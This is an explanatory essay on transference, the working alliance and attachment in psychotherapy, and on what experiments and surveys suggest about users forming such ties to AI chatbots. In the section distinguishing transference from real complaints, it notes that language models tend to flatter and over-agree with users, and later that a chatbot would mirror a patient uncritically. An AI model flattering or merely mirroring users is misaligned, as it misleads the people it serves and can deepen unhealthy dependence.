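# Transference toward AI Systems and What Research on the Therapeutic Alliance Predicts

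## What transference, the working alliance and attachment are

Transference occurs when a person applies to someone new the feelings, expectations and behaviour they learned with an important earlier figure. A patient whose father punished every mistake may expect the same from a therapist who has never raised her voice. The working alliance, or "the alliance", is the collaboration between client and therapist, which consists of their trust in each other and their agreement on the treatment's goals and methods. Both ideas come from psychoanalysis, the talking treatment Sigmund Freud developed from the 1890s, and both are now used well beyond it. Psychologists have since produced transference in experiments with people who were not in therapy, and have found that clients who report a better alliance tend to do better in treatment.

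Nobody developed the ideas of transference and the working alliance with machines in mind. But millions of people now tell chatbots about their marriages, fears and low moods, and a program that answers patiently at any hour partly resembles a therapist. Whether findings about therapists apply to chatbots may depend on which process is involved, so it helps to distinguish the terms. These include attachment, a term from research on infants and their mothers that people confuse with the other two in everyday speech.

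### Freud and transference

Freud first encountered transference as an obstacle to treatment. *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), which he wrote with the physician Josef Breuer, describes a woman who had once wished that a man she was talking to would kiss her, then put the wish out of her mind. Years later, at the end of a session, she had a similar wish about Freud. It horrified her, she did not sleep, and she could do no useful work at the next session. Once Freud found out what was blocking her, the next thing she remembered was the earlier wish. He called the episode a "false connection" because her feeling was real but was originally about the other man.

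At the end of 1900, a young woman whom Freud called Dora broke off her analysis with him after about three months. In his 1905 account, Freud blamed himself for not noticing the transference until it was too late. He thought that by leaving, she had taken on him the revenge she wanted to take on a family friend who had made advances to her. After this failure, he treated transference as both the main obstacle to analysis and its best instrument, because the patient repeated the old relationship in the consulting room, where the analyst could observe it directly.

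Positive transference consists of affectionate, trusting or erotic feelings toward the therapist, and negative transference of hostile or mistrustful ones. Countertransference is the therapist's own emotional reaction to the patient, which Freud traced to the therapist's unresolved conflicts.

### From transference to the alliance

If a patient's goodwill toward the analyst is itself a transference, how can the patient step back and examine transference? Elizabeth Zetzel, a psychoanalyst in Boston, answered in 1956 by separating out a "therapeutic alliance", in which the patient's more mature side cooperates with the analyst. She thought the capacity for it grew out of early trust between mother and child, so some patients would need help with it before interpretation could be useful to them.

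Ralph Greenson, an analyst in Los Angeles, gave the idea its more common name, the "working alliance", in 1965. He defined it as the relatively rational, non-neurotic rapport that lets a patient work purposefully in analysis. He arrived at the concept through patients who attended and talked but whose treatment had stalled because they had never joined him in looking at their own reactions. For example, a patient's fury at the analyst is transference, but the patient may still attend, keep talking and show the alliance by being willing to wonder where the fury comes from.

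Some analysts rejected the distinction between the alliance and transference. Charles Brenner argued in 1979 that cooperation that looks sensible has the same unconscious sources as everything else a patient does, and that an analyst who doesn't examine it will miss things. For example, a patient may cooperate because they are obeying the analyst as they would a parent. The objection is fair, and it applies to any questionnaire on the alliance, since a client who agrees with the treatment and one who is anxious to please can give the same answers.

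In the same year the American psychologist Edward Bordin took the alliance out of psychoanalysis altogether. He argued that one exists wherever a person who wants to change works with someone who offers to help, whatever the method, and he extended the point to teachers and students. He divided it into three components:

- Goals: client and therapist agree on what they are trying to change.
- Tasks: they agree on what each of them will do about it, and the client sees the point of doing it.
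- Bond: they trust, like and respect each other.

The goals, tasks and bond differ between treatments. A behaviour therapist may ask a client who fears lifts to ride one every day and write down how it went, whereas a psychoanalyst asks the client to say whatever comes to mind. Telling a therapist one's most shameful thoughts takes a different kind of trust from handing over a completed form. Bordin therefore thought that no single kind of alliance is ideal for every therapy, and that an alliance's strength depends on how well the demands of the method fit the therapist and client.

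The bond is only one part of the alliance. A client can be very fond of a therapist and not know what the treatment is for. Similarly, a person may talk warmly to a chatbot every evening without ever agreeing with it on a goal.

### One client, three parts of a relationship

The psychologists Charles Gelso and Jean Carter proposed in 1985 that every therapy relationship contains transference, a working alliance and a "real relationship". They used "real relationship" to mean the part in which two people are genuine with each other and see each other more or less as they are.

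Nadia, an invented client, sees a therapist because she dreads meetings at work. When she was a child, her father would go silent for days if she disappointed him. In the sixth session the therapist pauses before answering a question, and Nadia says, "You've gone quiet. You've given up on me." This is transference, because she has taken an ordinary pause for her father's silence. A little later she says, "I hated writing down my thoughts before Monday's meeting, but I can see why we're doing it." This is part of the alliance, specifically agreement on a task. On her way out she says, "You have a terrible cold. Go home." She has noticed something true about the therapist and responded with kindness, which belongs to the real relationship.

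Sorting the remarks this way requires knowing the facts. If the therapist had lost interest, Nadia's first remark would have been accurate. Counselling textbooks warn therapists against attributing every complaint to transference, and the warning applies to chatbots too. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Language models do tend to flatter their users, so many of these people were probably right, and their complaint need not be explained as transference.

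The real relationship is the part that fits a chatbot least well. A user can be sincere with a program and see it accurately as a program. In an Elon University survey, 73% of respondents said they were open and honest when they chatted with AI. It is unclear what would count as genuineness from the program, though 36% of respondents agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

### Attachment, and what resembles it

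The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory from the 1950s to explain why young children suffer so much when separated from their mothers, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth tested it by watching infants with their mothers at home and in the laboratory. An attachment is a lasting tie to a particular figure whom a person seeks for closeness, comfort and security, and whose absence distresses that person. Researchers recognise one by four functions:

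- Seeking closeness: the person tries to stay near the figure or in touch with them.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure when frightened, ill or upset.
- Secure base: the person explores and takes risks more readily because the figure is there to return to.
- Separation distress: the person protests or grieves when the figure is absent or lost.

A toddler in a park shows all of them within half an hour. In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended attachment theory to adult romantic love. For most adults, a partner, parent or close friend serves the same functions.

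The secure base is easy to overlook. Someone who talks to an attachment figure every night for comfort but goes out less and less has a safe haven, but perhaps not a secure base.

In transference, a person applies expectations formed with an earlier figure to a new one, which can happen within minutes of meeting. Attachment is a tie to the new figure in particular, and it usually takes months or longer to form. A client may show a lot of transference without ever becoming attached to the therapist.

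Attachment also differs from weaker things such as liking and habit. People like many colleagues whom they would never call in a crisis, so when 31% of the users in the Elon University survey say they consider their chatbot a friend, that alone does not show attachment. Regular use does not show it either. A person who opens the same app every night out of habit will be content with any replacement that works as well, whereas an attached person wants that particular app. One respondent to the same survey said they would drop their current tool "for a better one with zero emotional response".

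Anthropomorphism is a separate concept. It means attributing human traits to things that are not human, as sailors do when they name their boats. In the Elon sample, 19% had given their chatbot a name, but researchers can't tell from a name alone whether the person would turn to the chatbot when afraid.

The last related concept is the one-sided tie to a media figure, which Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called "para-social" in 1956, when television hosts had begun to address viewers as if they were friends. The host cannot answer the viewer and does not know that the viewer exists. The description only partly fits chatbots, because they do answer and many now store details from one conversation to the next. It fits in that the user may care about the chatbot, while nobody has shown that the chatbot cares about anything.

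People also differ in attachment style, which is how they generally approach close relationships. Psychologists describe it in adults with two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is fear of rejection. Someone high on it worries that a partner will leave and often looks for reassurance. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness. Someone high on it keeps feelings private and dislikes depending on others. A person can be high on both, and psychologists call people who are low on both secure. Both dimensions vary by degree among ordinary people, and neither is a diagnosis.

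### Assistants, companions and therapy chatbots

A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions and carries out almost any kind of task. Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, as friends or partners. The Autonomy Institute (2025), a British research organisation, describes companions as digital personas that simulate a social relationship through continuing, personalised interaction, often with an avatar, an adjustable personality and a long memory. A therapy chatbot, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, is meant to deliver psychological treatment. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) divides chatbots and apps slightly differently, into general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps.

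Users do not keep to these categories. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika to help them write. General assistants also have far more users. In the Elon survey, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT and 1% named Character.AI. Findings from companion apps therefore describe a small and probably unusual subset of the people who talk to AI about their feelings.

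Most of these products now run on large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust it using the choices of people who compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. This makes the model more likely to give similar answers, so its manner toward a user partly reflects what those people liked.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

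Published estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from 4% to almost half, mostly because pollsters have asked different people about different things. The narrowest question, which the Pew Research Center asked American adults in February 2026, produced the lowest figures. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who use them to search for information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for emotional support at 20% among people aged 18 to 29, 13% at 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over.

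The Elon survey, from May 2026, gives results close to Pew's two figures, even though it classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". That class includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Rainie and Husser report that 66% of the class had used AI to entertain themselves, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% when lonely. That works out to roughly 9% of adult internet users who discuss their feelings with AI and 5% who turn to it when lonely.

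The share is higher when surveys ask about information as well as support. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,343 American adults for the health-policy organisation KFF, found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Gotkine's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reported that almost one in five adolescents use AI for mental health advice.

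British figures look higher. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in 2025 that one person in three had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, and that 4% did so daily. The headline of eWeek's report, *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), overstates this finding, since social interaction is not therapy. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found a figure of 31%, but only among people who use language models at least weekly. Their question also covered help with important decisions as well as talking through problems. They recruited online, and 89% of respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good, so the sample may lean towards people comfortable with such tools.

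*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress, 47.0% had. People high in attachment anxiety were more likely to have done so, but most of that difference disappeared after controlling for distress. People high in attachment avoidance were less likely to have done so, even when they were equally distressed.

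## How transference works, and whether chatbots set it off

A therapist who suspects transference can rarely prove it. When Nadia hears rejection in a pause, she may be reacting to her father, she may feel rejected by everybody, or the therapist may really have lost patience. In 1990 the psychologist Susan Andersen, of New York University, published the first of a long series of experiments that separate these explanations by controlling what participants know about a stranger. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results.

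### Andersen's experiments

The usual experiment takes two sessions. In the first, participants name someone important to them, such as a parent, a partner or a close friend, and describe that person in sentences of two to six words, half favourable and half unfavourable. They then rank the sentences by how well each fits. If Nadia chose her father, she might write "plays the flute", "hates being late", "is proud of his garden" and "goes quiet when annoyed".

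Some weeks later, the participants return for what they believe is an unrelated study and read about a stranger. The description mixes a few of their own sentences with filler unrelated to the important person. Nadia would read that the stranger plays the flute and hates being late, among other details, but nothing about going quiet.

Participants then take a memory test in which they rate how confident they are that each sentence on a list appeared in the description. Some sentences are true of the important person but were not in the description. Participants tend to be too confident that they read these, so Nadia would be inclined to remember reading that the stranger goes quiet when annoyed, when that detail came from her knowledge of her father.

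Nadia's false memories might come from the description itself, if anyone who reads about a punctual flautist imagines a person who sulks. Andersen therefore pairs each participant with another who reads the same description, an arrangement psychologists call a yoked control. Nadia is paired with Tom, and the description they read resembles her father but nobody in Tom's life. Since both read the same words, any extra false memories Nadia has must come from what she brought to the experiment.

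The remaining difference between them is that Nadia wrote some of the sentences herself, and people remember their own phrases well. To control for this, Andersen had some participants also describe an unimportant acquaintance or a type of person, then built strangers from those descriptions. The false memories were stronger when the stranger resembled someone important to the participant.

Feelings also carry over. Participants like a stranger more if the stranger resembles someone they love rather than someone they dislike, and their faces show it while they are still reading about the stranger. In one experiment, participants looked even more pleased when they read about a loved person's faults than about the good points, as though they were used to forgiving those faults. Participants also expect acceptance from a stranger who resembles someone they get on with, and rejection from one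 who resembles someone they don't. Neither expectation appears in the control condition.

The two kinds of reaction can conflict. Adults whose parent had abused them briefly showed pleasure at a stranger who resembled that parent, but they expected the stranger to reject them.

Expectations can also change how the other person behaves. Berk and Andersen had participants read a description that made a stranger resemble someone they liked or disliked, then talk by telephone to that stranger, who knew nothing about the experiment. Judges who did not know which description the participant had read then listened to the stranger's half of the call. The strangers sounded warmer when they had been described as resembling someone the participant liked, presumably because the participants had been warmer to them.

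When someone new resembles a parent or partner, people describe themselves differently and become more like they usually are with that parent or partner. In experiments by Brumbaugh and Fraley, participants felt the same anxiety and avoidance toward a potential date who resembled a former partner as they had felt with that partner.

None of this seems to need much thought. The false memories last for weeks, and they appear even when experimenters flash the resembling traits too briefly for participants to notice. Researchers in another laboratory found the effect more likely when they tested people at a time of day that didn't suit their body clock, as one would expect of a habit that takes effort to override.

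Facial resemblance can also set off transference. In *Facial-feature resemblance elicits the transference effect* (2010), Kraus and Chen gave an upcoming partner facial features like those of someone important to the participant. Participants drew conclusions about the partner that fitted the important person, judged the partner accordingly, and described themselves more as they are with that person. A third laboratory blended photographs of a loved one and a stranger, and participants were more willing to call the blended face trustworthy or intelligent.

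Andersen and her colleagues review mostly their own work, but results from other laboratories make it unlikely that the effect depends on one group's methods. Their version of transference is milder than Freud's. It requires no repressed wish and can concern a recent friend as easily as a parent, and they call their account "distinctively non-Freudian". They have shown that people apply knowledge of one person to another without noticing, but it is less certain whether this also explains a patient's fury at an analyst.

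### Luborsky's relationship patterns

Lester Luborsky, a psychotherapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for transference in what patients say during treatment. In the 1970s he devised a way of coding transcripts that he named the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme. Judges first pick out the stories a patient tells about dealings with other people, ideally ten or more. In each story they mark three things:

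- Wish: what the patient wanted from the other person.
- Response of other: how the other person reacted, or how the patient expected them to react.
- Response of self: what the patient then felt or did.

The judges count how often each wish, response of other and response of self comes up, and the most common of each make up the patient's theme. Nadia might tell stories about her manager, her sister and an old boyfriend. If in most of them she wants reassurance, the other person withdraws, and she apologises and blames herself, that pattern is her theme.

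The method can test for transference when patients also tell stories about their therapists. In 1992 Deborah Fried, Paul Crits-Christoph and Luborsky compared patients' stories about their therapists with their stories about other people. A patient's two sets of stories resembled each other more than they resembled the stories of other patients. Like Andersen's yoked control, the comparison with other patients accounts for the fact that any two patients will overlap to some extent, since most people want closeness and fear rejection.

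Luborsky's method cannot show that a patient has misjudged anyone, since Nadia's manager, sister and boyfriend may all have been cold to her. But the method works on ordinary conversation, so researchers could use it on chat logs, where people often complain to a chatbot about the chatbot itself.

### What happens when therapists talk about transference

Psychoanalysts since Freud have thought it might help to point out when patients repeat old patterns with their therapists. A Norwegian group led by Per Høglend tested this in the First Experimental Study of Transference Interpretations (FEST), which randomly assigned 100 patients with depression, anxiety, personality disorders or interpersonal problems to one of two versions of the same therapy. *Manual for transference work scale* (Ulberg, Amlo and Høglend, 2014) describes the difference. With 52 patients, therapists discussed their relationship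 with the patient. They might ask how the patient felt about them, ask what the patient thought they felt, or link what was happening between them to a pattern that went back to childhood. One therapist asked, "You say you miss getting clearer advice and feedback from me?" and then asked what the patient felt about that. With the other 48, the same therapists avoided the subject and made similar interpretations about relationships outside therapy.

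Treatment was weekly for up to a year, and the therapists kept to their instructions. Raters scored interventions of this kind on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.7 in the transference group and 0.1 in the comparison group.

Both groups improved a good deal, and on average neither did better than the other. The researchers had also rated the quality of each patient's relationships over a lifetime, from stable and mutual to dependent or exploitative. Patients with poor relationships gained more from such talk, although most theorists would have expected those with good relationships to cope best with it. The difference was still there three years after treatment ended. According to *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel, Binder and colleagues, 2020), which summarises the later analyses, women with poor relationships benefited a lot, while men with good ones did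 slightly worse than they would have done without it. The benefit seemed to come through greater insight.

These subgroup results call for some caution. The researchers chose quality of relationships as a moderator in advance, but in the subgroup analyses they accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the customary 5%. The groups were also small. When Siegel and colleagues coded recordings to find out why the two subgroups had responded so differently, they had 21 women and 21 men across both versions of the therapy. They found the therapists about equally protective and affirming with everyone, so a difference in warmth does not seem to explain the result.

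The same research community then repeated the trial with depressed adolescents aged 16 to 18. Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021), in *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, randomised 70 patients, 39 to therapy with discussion of the transference and 31 to therapy without it, and analysed 69 after one withdrew. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, a clinician's rating of things like friendships, insight and tolerance of emotion, but they did on depression. Their average scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, where lower is better, were similar when treatment ended, but a year later they were 8.4 in the transference group and 14.8 in the other.

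That is a sizeable gap, but it concerns a secondary outcome, and only 46 of the 69 patients filled in the questionnaire at the last follow-up. The researchers had also planned for 100 patients, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference on the main outcome.

The two trials suggest that talking about transference helps some patients and makes little difference to many. They do not test whether transference occurs, because patients in the comparison groups presumably experienced it too, and their therapists did not discuss it. Likewise, whether a chatbot should ever raise the subject is a separate question from whether its users experience transference.

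### What this predicts for chatbots

In Andersen's account, transference starts with a resemblance to someone familiar, and a few written sentences are enough to create one. A chatbot that writes like someone the user knows should therefore set it off. The most likely cues are habits of speech, such as a pet name, a way of softening bad news or a tendency to correct people. If the chatbot has a face, that should matter too, and companion apps often let users choose one. A companion with an invented biography offers more points of resemblance than an assistant without one. But an assistant's manner could still set off transference, since Andersen's participants needed only a handful of details.

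The same chatbot should therefore affect different users differently. An assistant that gives short answers might remind one user of her father and another of nobody. This is the most useful prediction because it distinguishes transference from the ordinary effects of friendly design. *I am here for you* (2025) showed adolescents a chatbot with a "relational" style and one with a "transparent" style. They felt emotionally closer to the relational one, with average ratings of 3.62 against 2.83, and trusted it somewhat more, but found the two equally helpful. The result is useful to designers deciding how warm a chatbot should be, but it isn't evidence for or against transference, since a warmer style can please nearly everyone, whatever their history.

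The telephone experiment suggests that a user's expectations can also affect the chatbot's replies. A language model tends to follow the tone of the conversation so far, so a user who expects coldness and writes curtly may well get brisker replies, and will then have some evidence for the expectation.

It is harder to tell from the human experiments whether transference requires the user to believe that the chatbot has a mind, because Andersen's participants always thought the stranger was a real person. The answer may differ by effect. False memories seem to need only an association between some traits and others, and there is no obvious reason why this should depend on whether the traits belong to a person or a chatbot. Expecting rejection is different, because rejection requires someone to do the rejecting. A user who is sure that a program feels nothing has no reason to fear its disapproval,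 but may fear it anyway.

### Whether transference needs another person

Several psychoanalysts and scholars of technology have argued about transference to chatbots, and they disagree partly because they mean different things by the word.

If transference is something the patient does, a chatbot only has to prompt it. Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, take roughly this view. They cite users of early therapy chatbots, one of whom wrote, "I love Woebot so much. I hope we can be friends forever." They think transference could develop from such affection, and may already have, though the affection alone is not transference. They imagine a patient whose mother constantly judged her. She is relieved that a chatbot cannot judge her, but she still associates judgement with authority, so she comes to look down on the chatbot and stops taking its help seriously.

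The example is a good one because the user's reaction depends on knowing that the chatbot is a machine. Holohan and Fiske also warn against assuming that transference to a program will look like transference to a therapist. They regard transference as a product of the whole setting, including the room, the weekly hour and the end of the session, and a chatbot that is available all night changes most of that. *Beyond humanism* adds that transference describes many users better than deception does, because people can project feelings onto a chatbot without being fooled about what it is.

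The opposing view is that transference needs a second person who has a body and an unconscious. Govrin's *Beyond the black box* (2025) describes a patient called Rebecca, a 29-year-old designer who copied her therapist's clothes and phrases and sent the therapist many gifts and emails. The therapist became foggy and withdrawn in sessions, and eventually realised that this was a response to having no room to be a separate person. Saying so was the turning point of the treatment. Govrin argues that a chatbot would have had no such reaction to notice. It would have accepted the gifts and mirrored Rebecca, and she would have found in it the perfect partner for her wish to merge with someone.

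This is a persuasive account of what the therapist contributed, although Rebecca's time with the chatbot is imaginary and Govrin admits that it might have gone better than he supposes. But it shows that a chatbot would handle her transference badly, not that she would have none. The story only works if she brings her old pattern to the chatbot, and Govrin also accepts that people project feelings and fantasies onto algorithms.

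Andersen's experiments count against any stronger version of the claim. Most of the strangers in them existed only as a few written sentences, with no body or unconscious, yet participants still responded to them. A psychoanalyst could reply that this is transference only in a narrow sense, and that the fuller sense includes what two people make of it together. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes the statement that chatbots cannot take part in transference true by definition.

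Rabeyron (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, takes a middle position. The French analyst Jacques Lacan held that patients treat the analyst as a "subject supposed to know", meaning someone who already understands what is wrong with them. A chatbot that has an answer to everything fits this role well, perhaps better than an analyst. But analysts work with transference by examining the feelings it stirs up in themselves, and a program has no feelings to examine. Rabeyron therefore expects the dynamic of transference to be among the hardest parts of analysis to reproduce.

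Users may also just be playing. People talk to photographs and gravestones without being confused about who is listening. In the study behind *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026), participants going through life changes talked to a chatbot that took on the identity of objects they owned. Some began to treat it as the person they associated with the object, and told it things they had not told that person. They wanted to talk to someone they missed, and they used the chatbot to do it. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* likewise proposes a new term for what users feel toward AI and distinguishes it from transference.

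Playing along and transference can look identical in a transcript, but Andersen's memory test offers a way to tell them apart. Someone pretending that a chatbot is her sister knows which of the sister's traits she has supplied herself. In transference, people lose track of this and mistake what they remember about someone else for something they learned from a stranger.

### The nearest experiments

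The best evidence on whether users must believe their partner is human comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 492 German university students for a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Participants answered each question and then read their partner's answer, but there was no live partner. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand, some from other students and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model they had prompted to invent six students. Participants rated closeness by choosing among nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles.

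In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After personal questions, they felt closer to the invented students, whose answers a model wrote, than to the real ones, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. After small talk, closeness did not differ significantly.

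The second study varied whether participants believed the answers they read came from a person or an AI, both for the model's answers and for the real students' answers. Those who believed the answers came from an AI reported less closeness at the end, at 3.72 against 4.17. But closeness still rose by about one point over the fifteen minutes, even among those who knew they were reading a machine's answers. People who thought their partner was an AI also wrote less, about 182 words against 198, so part of the difference in closeness may come from how much they wrote.

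The full title ends "but only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the study's results support. The model's advantage over real students would have to be significantly larger with the human label than with the AI label, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.155). Kleinert and colleagues did show that believing in a human partner increases closeness, and that closeness also develops without that belief. The model they used was already old when they published, and its answers could not respond to anything the participants wrote.

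Closeness alone does not establish transference. The researchers did not ask these students about their parents or friends, so we can't tell whether those who felt closest had been reminded of someone. They also excluded anyone with mental health problems or in therapy, which leaves out many of the people clinicians would most like to know about.

Psychologists have long known that people like those who are similar to them. A second group of experiments tests whether users likewise prefer a chatbot whose personality resembles their own, with mixed results. *Vibe Check* (2025) reviews earlier studies, several of which found such a preference. One found no benefit from matching a health chatbot's personality to the user's, and another found that people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented their own.

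In a much larger test, reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) asked 1,000 people in Britain to discuss a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against. Matching the user's personality did not help. Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted model about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Perhaps two reserved partners converse awkwardly, or perhaps people have become used to outgoing chatbots. But matching opinions had a clear effect. Participants found a model that shared their view warmer, more competent and more trustworthy.

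These results do not count for or against transference, because they concern chatbots that resemble the user rather than, say, the user's mother. They do show that an effect well known among humans can fail with a chatbot on one dimension and hold on another, so Andersen's results may not carry over. They also show the limits of ratings, since participants judged the model that agreed with them to be more persuasive, but the one that disagreed changed their minds more.

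Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, come closest to observing a relationship carry over. They surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, and 110 of them then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot the researchers provided. How participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week their impressions of the two converged.

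This looks like transference from one chatbot to another, but it could also have other explanations. Some people rate everything highly, and they would score both chatbots well even if neither reminded them of the other. The study lacked a yoked control, which would have ruled this out. In Andersen's experiments, the resemblance takes effect as soon as participants have read the description, whereas here the two impressions started out different and became more similar over weeks. That fits people getting to know a new chatbot, and using it much as they use the old one, at least as well as it fits transference. The study also didn't test whether people transfer feelings about a person to a chatbot.

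### An experiment that would settle the matter

In 2021 Holohan and Fiske wrote that nobody had studied transference in therapy with AI. Experiments since then have varied the chatbot's style, label, opinions and personality, but none modelled the chatbot on each participant's father or sister, and perhaps nobody has yet. The experiment would not be difficult, since it needs only Andersen's two sessions and Kleinert's labels.

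In the first session, participants would describe an important person they get on with, another they don't, and an acquaintance who matters little to them. Some weeks later, in what seems to be a different study, they would chat for fifteen minutes with a chatbot that shows a few traits of one of the three, mixed with filler. Each participant would be yoked to a second participant, who talks to the same chatbot but has described nobody it resembles. Half of the participants would learn that they are talking to a program, and half would believe that it is a person.

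For the traits, the researchers would do better to use ways of talking that a person and a program can both show, such as joking when things get serious, praising rarely or answering a question with another question. A trait like "plays the flute" is absurd in a program that has told the user what it is, and that alone could weaken the effect under the AI label. The researchers would also have to fix most of the replies in advance, because a model that writes its replies freely would adapt to each user, and the two members of a yoked pair would no longer have met the same partner.

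Afterwards, participants would take the memory test and report how much they liked their partner, whether they expected the partner to accept or reject them, and how they would describe themselves at that moment. They would also report whether they thought the partner had a mind, since some people will believe that a program has one and others will suspect that a human partner is a program.

If users' own responses are enough to produce transference, participants whose chatbot resembles their own father should misremember and prejudge it more than their yoked partners do, and the difference should be about the same whether the chatbot is labeled human or AI. If transference requires believing that the other party is human, the difference should disappear when participants know they are talking to a program. A mixed result seems at least as likely, in which the false memories persist under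 the AI label but the fear of rejection does not. That would mean that people use memory to fill in what they don't know about a chatbot, much as they do with a stranger, but care less about being rejected by it. If participants treat the program as their father but accurately remember which traits they supplied, they are pretending rather than showing transference.

The study would have to be large, because it would test whether the label changes the size of another effect, and this takes many more participants to detect than the effect itself. Kleinert's second study had 334 people and left a question of the same form undecided. The new study would also provide little evidence about transference that builds up over months. For that, researchers could apply Luborsky's coding to the logs of long-term users and check whether the stories people tell about a chatbot's failings match their stories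 about their families better than they match other users' stories.

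## Whether users become attached to chatbots, and which users do

If a chatbot can be an attachment figure, attachment theory predicts that people will seek it out, use it as a safe haven and a secure base, and be distressed when they lose it. The theory also predicts that people high in attachment anxiety will become attached more readily than others, and people high in attachment avoidance less readily.

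Many researchers ask only how close users feel to a chatbot, which is a weaker test of attachment than Bowlby's four functions. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", and Harvard's D3 research institute reports that Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But feeling close isn't enough to show attachment, since the students in Kleinert's experiments felt closer to a partner within fifteen minutes, which is far too soon for attachment to form.

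### Seeking closeness

Frequent users of companion apps report stronger attachment to them. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a study of long-term users in mainland China, found a standardised coefficient (β) of 0.438 between frequency of use and emotional attachment, so users one standard deviation above average in frequency scored about 0.44 standard deviations above average in attachment. The researchers took this as a sign of the closeness-seeking that Bowlby described. It may be, but people also open apps out of habit, and a company can increase use by making its app hard to leave.

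*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants sent in timestamped screenshots, and on average they kept to their task on 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had continued playing after the trial, while 14 of the Replika users (22%) had continued talking to Replika and six were still doing so at the time of the survey.

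So after three weeks of daily conversation, most people did not want more of it. Wordle is a demanding comparison, since millions of people play it every day out of habit without being attached to it. The participants also hadn't chosen Replika, and people who download a companion because they want one may respond differently. Perhaps the six who carried on were people who wanted a companion.

### Safe haven

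There is much better evidence that people turn to chatbots when they are upset. Nearly half of the severely distressed adults in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* had done so. In a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, reported by Silicon Canals, 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. At least a third reported one or more "attachment-related behaviours", but these included using polite language, which people also use with strangers.

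Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for attachment in what people write. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-level scale:

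- None: the user treats Claude as a tool for getting things done.
- Mild: the user enjoys a comfortable routine with Claude, but their sense of worth does not depend on it.
- Moderate: the user has a strong emotional tie that takes the place of other relationships, as in "you understand me better than anyone".
- Severe: the user's identity is bound up with Claude, as in "I don't know who I am without you".

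Severe attachment was rare, appearing in more than one in 10,000 conversations but fewer than one in 300. Severe vulnerability, the most common severe problem the researchers looked for, appeared in one in 300. Their closer analysis of moderate and severe attachment covered 4,150 conversations, or about 0.3% of the total.

These figures count conversations, and the researchers could not link conversations by the same user, so the figures don't show how many people are attached. One attached user may account for dozens of conversations and also have others, about a spreadsheet for example, that the model would correctly grade as showing no attachment. The grading was also approximate. Across everything the researchers measured, the model came within one level of the human graders more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

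In the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist. The next most common role was romantic partner, followed by friend and adviser. In one group of severe cases, users had given their romantic partner a name and an anniversary, and kept files to preserve its identity between conversations. More than half of these users described the relationship as real rather than role play.

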